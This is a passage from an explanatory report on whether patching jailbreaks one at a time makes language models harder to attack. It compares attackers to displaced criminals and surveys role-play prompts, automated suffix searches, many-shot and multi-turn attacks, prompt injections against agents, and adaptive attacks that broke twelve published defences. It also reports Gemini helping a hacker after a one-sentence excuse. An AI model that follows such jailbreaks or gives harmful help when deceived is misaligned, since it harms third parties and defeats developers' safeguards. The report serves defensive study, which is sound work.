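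The evaluations contained 572 separate checks for displacement or diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which advises police forces, gives the results by type.

| What might change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
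| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Overall, diffusion was about as common as displacement, but this is entirely due to the checks on place. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%, so most found no displacement. These checks are more relevant to AI because jailbreaks aren't tied to a physical location.

The percentages show how often researchers saw signs of displacement, not what share of the crime moved. A check that found one burglary in ten moving elsewhere would count the same as one that found nine in ten. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many of the studies had designs too weak for firm conclusions and that most couldn't compare the size of the displacement with that of the gain. In 13 studies that allowed this comparison for displacement to other places, the displacement was smaller than the gain on average.

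Some movement is also hard to see. Offenders may go to another police force's area or switch to internet fraud, which victims and police are less likely to notice. Studies that look only at the next few streets would miss anyone who moved across town, although a review of 43 studies of larger areas, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, also found displacement to be uncommon. Together, the studies are decent evidence against assuming that all crime moves, but weaker evidence about people who can switch methods without travelling.

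### Attackers who keep using what works

Computer attackers can be slow to switch to new attacks. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) start from the observation that web attackers had used only about 100 of some 50,000 reported software vulnerabilities. They attribute this to the effort needed to develop an exploit, a working attack on a particular vulnerability. Once an attacker has an exploit, reusing it takes little effort, so there is little reason to build another while the old one still brings in money.

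In their model, the number of machines an exploit can still reach after time t is

N × θ × e^(−λt)

where N is the number of machines in the target group, θ is the share that have the vulnerability and λ is the rate at which owners patch them. The attacker builds a new exploit when the old one has lost enough of its reach to justify the expense.

Suppose, with invented prices, that an exploit starts with 100,000 vulnerable machines, each worth $1 to the attacker, and that a replacement exploit costs $50,000. If owners patch 90% of the machines in six months, 68,000 are vulnerable after one month. A replacement would then add at most 32,000 machines, worth $32,000, which is less than it costs. It becomes profitable only after about 55 days, when half the machines are patched. If the replacement cost nothing, the attacker would have no reason to wait.

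Allodi and colleagues compared successive attacks on similar machines, using records from the security company Symantec that covered more than a million computers for up to three years. Attackers mostly reused the same vulnerability, and a second attack became more likely to use a new one only after about 800 days. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

The model also predicts that mass attackers will rarely build a second exploit for the same version of a program, since it would reach few new machines. This held for browser plug-ins, while the results for server software were unclear. The apparent exception, Internet Explorer, was due entirely to one pair of vulnerabilities. The exploit code for the second was essentially the code for the first, with some rearrangement and new variable names. The second exploit therefore took almost no work to build, so the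 model's reason for stopping at one didn't apply.

That exception may be more relevant to language models than the rule. Making a new jailbreak from a familiar attack family can be as easy as copying an exploit and changing its variable names. Attackers stick with what they have only when a new jailbreak would take weeks of original work.

The main result also calls for caution, because Allodi and colleagues couldn't tell which attacks came from the same person, and their regression explains only about 10% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. They also acknowledge that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce a similar pattern, though they think the competitive underground market in exploits makes this less likely.

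More importantly, their data come from a setting where the old exploit kept working on some machines because many owners were slow to patch. The results show that mass attackers don't move before they have to, but not that they stay put after their method fails. A company that runs its own chatbot can close a jailbreak for every user on the same day, so attackers have no unpatched machines left to exploit. When people can download a model and run it themselves, they can keep an old copy, and the slow patching in Allodi and colleagues' model describes that case much better.

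The finding does help a defender decide what to repair first. If mass attackers concentrate on a few low-effort methods, blocking those methods stops most current attacks, and defenders can leave thousands of theoretical weaknesses for later. Allodi and colleagues suggest that blocking the one exploit in common use may be enough to protect an old system from mass attack, and that defenders can then turn to more specialised attackers.

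### Who moves and who gives up

How much effort or money it takes to switch routes partly explains why a burglar might go home while a spammer registers a Russian address. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, switching also depends on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with other methods and targets, and how many opportunities are within reach. A casual shoplifter won't usually travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. A career criminal, or someone paying for a drug addiction, is more likely to find another target or learn another technique.

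People who lack the skill to devise a jailbreak can copy one that somebody else has posted. Closing a public jailbreak stops them until somebody posts a replacement, and then they can all switch to it at about the same time. Whether attackers move also depends on their motive. A fraudster who earns a living from a model has more reason to look for another way in than a teenager trying to make a chatbot swear, who may give up.

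Allodi and colleagues similarly distinguish mass attackers, who want many victims and don't much care which, from targeted attackers, who study a particular victim and may look for flaws nobody else knows about. Targeted attackers make only a small fraction of all attacks. That is reassuring if each attack does similar harm, but not if the targeted attackers are the dangerous ones.

A developer would need to know the displacement rate for each kind of attacker, because the average over all users could badly mislead it. Suppose 1,000 people use a forum jailbreak, and 990 give up when the developer closes it. Displacement is 1%, which is excellent by the standards of the studies above. But if the ten who switch to another route include the only two who were trying to make a weapon, closing the jailbreak has barely reduced the worst risk.

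### Blocked users of AI models

Companies that run language models have published some cases of users trying another approach after a refusal. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that a hacker it linked to China had asked the company's Gemini model for help with a compromised computer system. When Gemini refused, the hacker changed method by adding roughly one sentence, a claim to be taking part in a hacking competition. Gemini then helped, and the hacker used the same excuse in later requests.

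OpenAI reported a case in February 2026 that looks more like a change of tool. A user whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help in planning. How easily a blocked user can switch tools depends on how much safeguards differ between companies.

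These cases show that a refusal doesn't reliably stop state-linked groups, but we can't use them to estimate how often it fails. Threat reports describe users whom investigators caught and thought worth writing about, and people who give up after a refusal are unlikely to be among them. A company also can't normally see what a user does on a rival's service or on a private copy of a model. OpenAI learned what had happened in its case because the user came back, which most people who leave have no reason to do.

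A refusal also differs somewhat from a closed route. The hacker in Google's case hadn't been relying on a jailbreak that Google then fixed. To measure displacement after a repair, a developer could record which accounts were using a jailbreak before closing it, then count how many tried a different one over the following month. The developer would need a comparison group, because some users change methods anyway, and would have to link new accounts to banned ones. The count would still miss people who went elsewhere, unless other companies shared their records. None of the large developers appears to have published such a figure.

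Without one, the best guide is probably how hard it is to switch. Rewording a request or opening an account with another company is about as easy as registering a .ru address instead of a .cn one, which nearly all the spammers did within weeks. A developer whose repair leaves easy alternatives should expect anyone with a serious purpose to switch about as readily. If the next method takes weeks of expert work, many casual users will probably stop, at least until someone publishes a shortcut.

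## What happened when jailbreaks were patched one at a time?

Developers have been patching jailbreaks since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and users have kept finding more. People often call this whack-a-mole, a term that covers three outcomes with quite different implications for developers. The same attack may return with new wording, because the patch blocked a particular text without fixing the underlying flaw. A different attack may exploit another flaw. Or the next attack may work but take more effort.

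The attack that replaces a patched one can take more effort, so it helps to ask how much work an attacker now has to do as well as whether the patch removed the flaw. The developer has gained almost nothing if users can get a blocked jailbreak working again by changing a sentence, but a lot if they need an expert to work for a day on an unrelated method. Testers will report in both cases that they broke the model.

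### Role-play prompts

The first widely shared jailbreaks asked ChatGPT to play a character that had no rules. The best known was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which appeared on Reddit in December 2022. When OpenAI's updates stopped one wording, users posted another under a new version number, and by February 2023 they had reached at least the fifth version. OpenAI didn't announce each repair, so it is hard to say how long each version worked.

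*Do Anything Now*, a study that Shen, Chen and colleagues began in 2023, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared over a year. It found 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days, so much of the activity was rewording. But five of the prompts worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days, so its users had no need to reword it. When a public prompt keeps working for eight months, it shows that the developer failed to close a very weak point, not that closing it would have gained nothing.

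### Automated attacks in 2023

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues replaced the human prompt writers with a computer search. Their program looked for strings of characters that made a model likely to answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. They ran the search on models that anyone could download, and many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots.

The researchers had warned the companies, which blocked the published strings about when the paper came out. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, then sent Wired new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said the team had thousands more. The companies had acted quickly, but they blocked only individual strings, and the researchers' search could produce new ones of the same kind faster than anyone could list them.

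The strings looked like gibberish, so defenders could block many at once with a filter that rejected text too improbable to be ordinary writing. Attackers then turned to automated methods that produced readable prompts. In one method, described by Chao and colleagues in October 2023, a second language model reads the target's refusals and rewrites the prompt. This often succeeded in fewer than twenty tries, while the search for strings had needed many thousands.

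So the new attack took less computing than the one it replaced. A developer can make one attack harder and still end up less secure if somebody invents an easier one in the meantime.

### Long prompts and long conversations in 2024

Early in 2023, most language models could process only a few thousand words at once. A year later, some could process several hundred thousand, which made another kind of attack possible. In April 2024, Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions. The attack worked better with more examples.

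Anthropic found that after safety fine-tuning, the attack still worked but needed more examples in the prompt. This made the attack only slightly harder, because examples are easy to add. Checking and altering the prompt before it reached the model worked far better, cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test. Anthropic had told other developers about the attack before publishing it so they could prepare their own fixes.

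Microsoft researchers described a multi-turn attack in the same month. It starts with a harmless question and moves towards a harmful one over several messages, none of which needs to look dangerous. A filter that reads one message at a time can miss it, so Microsoft changed its filters to read the earlier conversation too. This covers many wordings but hasn't ended the problem. More than two years later, multi-turn attacks still made up the main jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, did about as well on it as GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran the test without its production filters, so it measures the model's own resistance and not the whole product's.

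Attackers in 2024 often didn't need any of these newer methods. That spring, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, now the AI Security Institute) tested four models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, basic attacks got harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when the researchers tried the same pattern five times. If the tries were independent, a model that blocked 63% of single attempts would still give a harmful answer within five tries about 90% of the time.

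### Agents and applications in 2025 and 2026

As companies connected models to email, files and websites, attackers gained more to steal and more places to hide instructions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make its Copilot assistant leak a company's internal data without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, which was slow compared with blocking a known jailbreak prompt.

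Developers have become much better at stopping prompt injections they already know about. OpenAI reports results for successive models on two sets of these attacks. The first set contains instructions hidden in material from connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. The second contains stronger versions of the attacks, aimed at web search and at the functions a model can call. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted.

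| Known prompt injections | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Search and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% |

On the stronger collection of static attacks, the failure rate fell from 57.7% to 9.0%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who knows which attacks still work can use one of them every time. Attackers can also adapt to a defence, and Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences that way. In August 2026 OpenAI added tests with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to search for new prompt injections.

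Some weaknesses lie outside the model. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle very sensitive information, limits connections to outside services and turns off features such as live web browsing, so a successful prompt injection has fewer ways to send data out. This fix is broad because it doesn't depend on recognizing the injection's wording.

In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that the security company Check Point had found a way around the sandbox OpenAI used for ChatGPT's previews of web pages it had written. The sandbox kept previews away from the user's ChatGPT data and asked for permission before they contacted outside sites, but it let pop-up windows open outside these restrictions. An attacker who got a malicious page into a conversation could use such a window to steal data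 or passwords, or to deliver malware. Check Point told OpenAI, which added safeguards on its servers to block the method.

Better refusal training would not have prevented this, because the fault was in how the application displayed web pages. The repair is also likely to last longer than a block on a particular prompt, because programmers can find and remove the permission that caused an ordinary software fault, and an attacker can't restore it by rewording a request. OpenAI may have made a similar mistake in another feature. The case fits the pattern of new attacks replacing blocked ones, except that here researchers found the new attack and reported it before publishing.

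Jailbreaks of the model itself continued alongside these application flaws. The security company Penligent, drawing on OpenAI's system card, reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. OpenAI's design had assumed that an attacker would need dozens or hundreds of exchanges to get serious help with hacking, and that finding a new jailbreak for each exchange would take a lot of work. But the jailbreaks UK AISI found kept working through long tasks, so an attacker who had one could avoid that work. OpenAI reproduced and closed the reported attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, which suggests that the fixes stopped particular attacks but left at least some related ones possible.

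### Old jailbreaks on new models

If developers closed every published jailbreak, an attacker would have to invent a new one. Many developers haven't closed them all. In December 2025 the testing company Giskard published *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, which tests models from eight developers in English, French and Spanish. Its jailbreak tests used only techniques that researchers had already published or that were otherwise well known, such as disguising a harmful request as an academic exercise or encoding it.

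Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of the attacks. Every Google model except Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted fewer than half, and the lowest score was 27%, so an attacker could expect nearly three in four old attacks to work on the weakest model. Google DeepMind helped fund the benchmark, so Giskard probably did not set out to make Google look bad.

Giskard found no meaningful link between a model's size and its resistance to jailbreaks. Smaller models sometimes did better, but Giskard thinks this was mostly because they couldn't follow the role-play or decode the message. A model that fails to understand an attack will look safe until its developer makes it more capable. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted disguised requests better, though their developers had also changed other parts of the training.

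Giskard concluded that progress on security is stagnating, but its jailbreak results are better evidence that developers differ in how many known vulnerabilities they fix. Its comparison showing no improvement over models from 18 months earlier measured false statements, not jailbreaks. Gemini 3.0 Pro also didn't share the low scores of Google's other models, which suggests that a developer can improve a good deal in one release.

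*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports 130 working jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The counts come from 0DIN, which pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI systems. All 11 of the Fable 5 jailbreaks were known before the model came out and worked on its first day. Hall calls 11 a minimum, because testing stopped when Anthropic suspended access to the model. The US government's directive came only three days after the launch, according to Anthropic's timeline.

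The fall from 91 to 11 is probably too large for the short testing period to explain entirely, but it doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. If the easiest of the 91 attacks is among the 11 that still work, an attacker who knows about it needs no more effort than before.

### Has the attack cost risen?

UK AISI comes closer to estimating how much effort it takes to attack a model at its weakest point. Its experts pose as attackers and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, one that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

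UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Experts asked both for help with biological misuse. They broke the first in 10 minutes by finding and applying a publicly known vulnerability. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than 7 hours, about forty times as long. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

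This is strong evidence that closing known jailbreaks can be worthwhile, because experts have to devise new ones only after the developer has closed the public ones. But UK AISI also credits better refusal training and extra monitoring, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, so quicker patching doesn't explain all of the improvement.

The improvement was also uneven. Davies (2025) gives further times from UK AISI's work in a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, and the table shows them beside the comparison above.

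| What UK AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Other harmful content and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Latest models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The differences between developers that Davies describes in *State of Jailbreaks* fit Giskard's results. Davies also found that downloadable models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Differences between kinds of request matter as much as those between developers for interpreting news about jailbreaks. Getting a new model to write something offensive on its release day is very little evidence of how hard it would be to get help with a pathogen.

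The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is based on only two measurements, on two systems, and both were for biological misuse, the domain that developers defend most heavily. UK AISI hasn't published a newer comparison of the same kind. Another fortyfold rise would have brought the time to about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, but some of the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks from 2026 took hours. Those jailbreaks were for cyberattacks, which are harder to guard against because security staff make many similar requests for legitimate reasons. They aren't evidence that jailbreaks for biological misuse have become faster, but they don't support the idea that jailbreak times are rising fortyfold every six months in every domain.

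OpenAI's own tests suggest further progress since then. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average, compared with between two and three at 41%. Anyone who can automate the attempts could still make 12 with little effort. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they still fail, and says the improvement holds over longer tasks.

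Expert time is an imperfect measure because only the first person to find a jailbreak has to spend it. If an expert takes seven hours to find a jailbreak and a thousand people copy it, the average is about 25 seconds per person. The developer can limit this copying by patching the jailbreak before it spreads. Fast patching is worth more when jailbreaks take longer to find, because each patch undoes several hours of work.

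Automation could also make hours of expert time a misleading measure. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a program is built, an attack may take a lot of computing but very little expert time. A useful series would need to report the money, computing and hours that attacks take.

### Why counting breaches misleads

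UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but four years of patching could still have made systems harder to break. A team with a 40-hour week would have broken both the system that took 10 minutes and the one that took 7 hours, and would have recorded the same result each time. An attacker willing to spend an hour would have had a good chance against only the first. Counting breaches can't reveal this difference until a system takes longer to break than the testers are willing to spend.

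Testers are also searching harder for jailbreaks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of high-end chip time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years. A developer searching that hard could find more jailbreaks in a stronger model than it had found in a weaker one.

Public claims are an even less reliable guide. Soon after Fable 5's release, a researcher claimed to have broken it. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's reply that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but a screenshot can't prove who is right either. Anthropic later reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but how much that means also depends on how hard people had tried to find one.

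Whether attacks get harder over time is a better test of whether patching works. By that test, developers achieved little against role-play prompts in 2023, when popular ones kept working for months, but a great deal against biological misuse on at least one leading system by 2025. For most other kinds of misuse, nobody has published comparable figures for how long attacks take on successive models. The biological measurements may not continue. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the two companies might not give UK AISI their new models to test. Without that access, outsiders would have to rely on attacks against released products or on what the companies chose to publish about their own models.

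## Why does safety fine-tuning fix one weakness and leave others?

Users often got a patched role-play prompt to work again by rewording it, which suggests that the model had learned to refuse that text without learning what was wrong with it. The way developers train refusals makes such narrow learning likely.

Engineers patch a jailbreak with safety fine-tuning by collecting prompts that use it, pairing each with a refusal, and adjusting the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it usually refuses. The examples don't include the reason for refusing. Suppose 500 examples each wrap a harmful request in the same role-play story. The model could fit all 500 equally well by refusing anything that contains the story, by refusing all role play, or by recognizing the harmful request inside. Only the last is what the developer meant to teach. A model that reacts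 to the story will miss a reworded version, and one that reacts to role play will refuse novelists' harmless requests.

### Gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations for why jailbreaks work on models that have had safety training. One is competing objectives, which arise because developers train a model to write plausible text and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can add a harmless-looking instruction that the model can't follow if it refuses, such as a restriction on how it may word its reply. Wei and colleagues tried an attack of this kind on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests and got answers to 8. When they reversed the added instructions to encourage refusal, they got none.

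Their other explanation, mismatched generalization, is that safety fine-tuning covers far fewer kinds of text than general training does. A model may learn to read a code from web text without ever seeing a refusal of a request written in that code. GPT-4 answered about a third of the harmful requests when both the request and the reply were in a common code. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% and mostly failed to understand the rest. Giskard suspected a similar lack of understanding in the smaller models it tested.

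The two explanations call for different remedies. A developer can close a gap in coverage by adding safety examples of the missing kind, although other gaps will remain. More examples may not resolve a conflict between objectives, because the developer still wants the model to follow instructions.

Training Claude v1.3 against one family of attacks seems to have worked broadly against that family but left the model open to unrelated attacks. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed, including one that worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4. The training covered much more than particular wordings and was too broad, since Claude also refused a harmless question inside a role-play prompt. But attacks that combined several simple techniques worked on up to 84% of the requests, and for every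 request at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded.

Wei and colleagues couldn't see the companies' training data, so they inferred the causes by looking at which attacks worked. Researchers still use their two categories. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by them, but this only shows that the categories are convenient. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says that why safeguards fail is still poorly understood.

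In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested mismatched generalization more directly by attacking gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download, with three familiar techniques. One technique on its own succeeded 14.3% of the time, and the best combinations 71.4%. Mismatched generalization would predict this if OpenAI's safety training had covered the techniques separately but not together.

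The evidence is thin, though. The test used 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, and the two percentages correspond to success in one of those categories and in five of them. Shida and colleagues also report a separate result for only one of the techniques, so another technique may have caused much of the rise by itself.

Other work suggests that narrow training examples can give broad protection. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects a few of a model's attention heads (components that relate the words of a text to one another) and adjusts how strongly they affect the output. After training only on plainly worded harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks. Adding handwritten jailbreaks and computer-generated strings to the training raised this only to 96.6%. In both cases, it also refused about 10% of harmless requests.

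This is good evidence that a defence doesn't always need examples of an attack family to stop it, though the figures are averages over known attacks.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Several apparently different attacks may also exploit a single flaw. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its reply. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token depends on those before it. The chance of a harmful answer is therefore

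P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose that before safety training, a model starts a harmful answer 80% of the time and completes 90% of the ones it starts, so it gives a harmful answer 72% of the time. If training cuts the chance of a harmful opening to 1% and changes nothing else, the model gives a harmful answer less than 1% of the time and looks safe. But an attacker who can get it past the opening will still succeed 90% of the time.

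Qi and colleagues found something close to this in two small models of the time, Llama 2 and Gemma. The safety-trained version of Llama 2 opened with one of two stock refusal phrases on 96% of 330 harmful requests. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of them. When the researchers started that version's replies with an apology and a refusal, the rate fell to 2%, so a few opening words reproduced most of the effect of safety training. When they started the safety-trained model's replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time, rising to 57% with forty tokens.

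Ordinary training does little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example answers don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. When developers instead reward a model for its own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever gets partway into a harmful answer, so the training hardly ever corrects what it would do there.

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples in which the reply starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities. The table shows attack success rates on the same 330 requests.

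| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the reply with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding a computer-generated string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling replies at different randomness settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The new examples contained no computer-generated strings or unusual settings, yet the training reduced all three kinds of attack and left the model almost as useful as before. This suggests that the three belong, at least partly, to one attack family. Fine-tuning can reduce several kinds of attack when developers aim it at a flaw they share. However, the string attack still worked half as often as before, and someone who knew about the repair could search for strings that made the model produce more of a harmful answer.

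It is less clear how well this describes current models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls safety training shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this, and its new measurements are of its own proposed defence. In that defence, the model assesses a request before deciding whether to answer, and the training mostly affects the assessment. OpenAI similarly trained gpt-oss-20b to reason about safety before replying. Its refusals may therefore depend less on their first few words, but Shida and colleagues still bypassed its refusals.

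### Repairs that work against each other

Repairing one weakness can also make another worse. Tramèr and Boneh proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that this is unavoidable for some tasks. They studied image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by slightly altering the image.

Their proof uses an artificial task in which a program must work out whether a hidden label is +1 or −1. The program gets one strong clue, which matches the label, say, 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak clues, each equal to 0.02 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000 averages +200 or −200, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98% of the time.

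Suppose one attacker can change every clue by up to 0.04. That is far too little to flip the strong clue, but it can move the sum of the weak clues from +200 to −200. Another attacker can make changes that total at most 2. This attacker can flip the strong clue from +1 to −1, but can move the sum of the weak clues by only 2. A program that relies on the strong clue therefore resists many small changes but not one large change, and a program that relies on the weak clues has the opposite problem.

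No mixture of the two avoids this. If the label is +1 and an attacker lowers every weak clue by 0.04, the strong clue still usually reads +1 but the weak clues lean towards −1. If the label is −1 and an attacker flips the strong clue, the program receives the same pattern. The correct answers are opposite, so any answer the program gives is wrong in one of the two cases. Its error rate, averaged over the two kinds of attack, is therefore at least 50%, no better than guessing.

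Tramèr and Boneh looked for the same conflict in handwritten digits and small photographs. They trained each program against whichever attack was strongest on each image, in effect fixing the weakest point image by image. These programs usually made 5% to 10% more errors than programs trained against a single kind of attack. In the worst case, with three kinds of noise on the digits, the program was right only about half the time.

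In that case, the programs' performance in training overstated their robustness. The attacks used in training found harmful changes by following the program's gradient, a mathematical signal. The programs had learned to obscure that signal without becoming much more robust, so attacks that didn't need it still worked.

Tramèr and Boneh caution that results for such simple tasks don't prove that real systems must have the same problem. They didn't study language models, but it's easy to imagine a similar conflict there. A model that refuses based on a few dangerous words will miss an attacker who replaces them, and one that goes by the overall tone will miss a dangerous request in a friendly message.

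### Defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke 12 defences. Most of these defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their developers' own tests, but those tests had mostly used static attacks or automated searches not adapted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of adaptive attack. Gradient attacks use the target model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. Reinforcement learning attacks train an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. Search attacks have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. Human attacks came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. All four work by repeatedly proposing attacks, scoring the results and revising the best attempts. The researchers chose the attacks they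 thought most likely to work on each defence.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Result of automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | about 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | succeeded in every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
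| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

The prompting defences add instructions or markings to indicate which text the model should obey. The trained defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. The secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check. Data Sentinel, for example, prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model doesn't repeat the word.

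MetaSecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two models shows what the training achieved. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%. On a standard set of fixed prompt injections, the training cut the success rate from 35% to 5%. Under the search attack, the rate fell only from 100% to 96%. The median number of tries before the first success rose by a factor of about 2.6, from 14 to 37, but that would make little difference to an automated attacker.

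Many of the successful attacks on the trained defences imitated messages from the system's operator. The models had been trained to ignore instructions from outsiders, but they hadn't been trained to recognize an outsider posing as someone with authority.

People did better than the automated search. Participants collectively broke the defences in all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since hundreds of people competed against a single run of the search. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

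Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, access to a filter's confidence score, which a company could hide. So the high success rates don't show that the defences are useless against casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having against them.

### Putting the attacker inside the training

Training on a fixed set of attacks can leave a model vulnerable to attacks outside that set, just as testing on a fixed set can miss them. In a task such as translation, a model that learns the common cases and fails on rare ones is still useful. Rare failures matter more in safety because an attacker looks for them and then uses them every time.

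Developers can instead search for new attacks while they train. If L measures how badly a model with parameters θ responds to a request under attack a, the aim is to find

min over θ of the average over requests of [ max over a of L(θ, request, a) ]

The inner part finds the attack that works best against the current model, and the outer part adjusts the model to resist it. The adjusted model has a new weakest point, so the search starts again. This process repeatedly fixes the weakest point first, thousands of times, without waiting for outsiders to find the next attack. If the search is good enough, the process gradually hardens the model against every attack within the search's range.

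According to Nasr and colleagues, this method is the only kind of adversarial training that has made image models meaningfully robust. Even there, it protects only against the kinds of change searched during training. A computer can quickly find a strong attack on an image model, but text is much harder to search. The search that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find one 20-token string. Repeating it for every request each time the model changes would take an enormous amount of computation.

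A weak search for attacks also gives weak protection. Data Sentinel was trained against a simulated attacker in much this way, but Nasr and colleagues still got past it by redefining the model's task in plausible language, a tactic the simulated attacker had presumably not tried.

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reports a repair that seems to do much better. The patch is a sequence of 50 artificial tokens that goes in front of every input and pushes a model towards the behaviour of a safer one. Training one took under two hours, and it adds less than 5 megabytes to a 13-gigabyte model. In tests of three jailbreak methods on three models, every attack succeeded without the patch and none succeeded with it.

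However, one of the three attack methods used fixed prompts from a public website, and another was a simplified search for strings. The third revised its prompts after reading the model's replies, but Arif and colleagues allowed it only five tries per request. MetaSecAlign would also have looked strong with a limit of five, since successful searches against it typically took 37 tries. Nobody tailored any of the methods to the patch. The zeros are good evidence that the patch stops known attacks by people who give up quickly, which is useful in an emergency. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks remain an open question.

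### The costs of repeated patching

A developer could patch more often, but each patch can do its own damage. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured this damage on requests similar to the one being patched. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight models had given a harmful answer. For each case, they had a language model write 19 variants of the harmful request and 10 similar but harmless requests. Five of the harmless requests kept the form of the original, and five reused its dangerous words.

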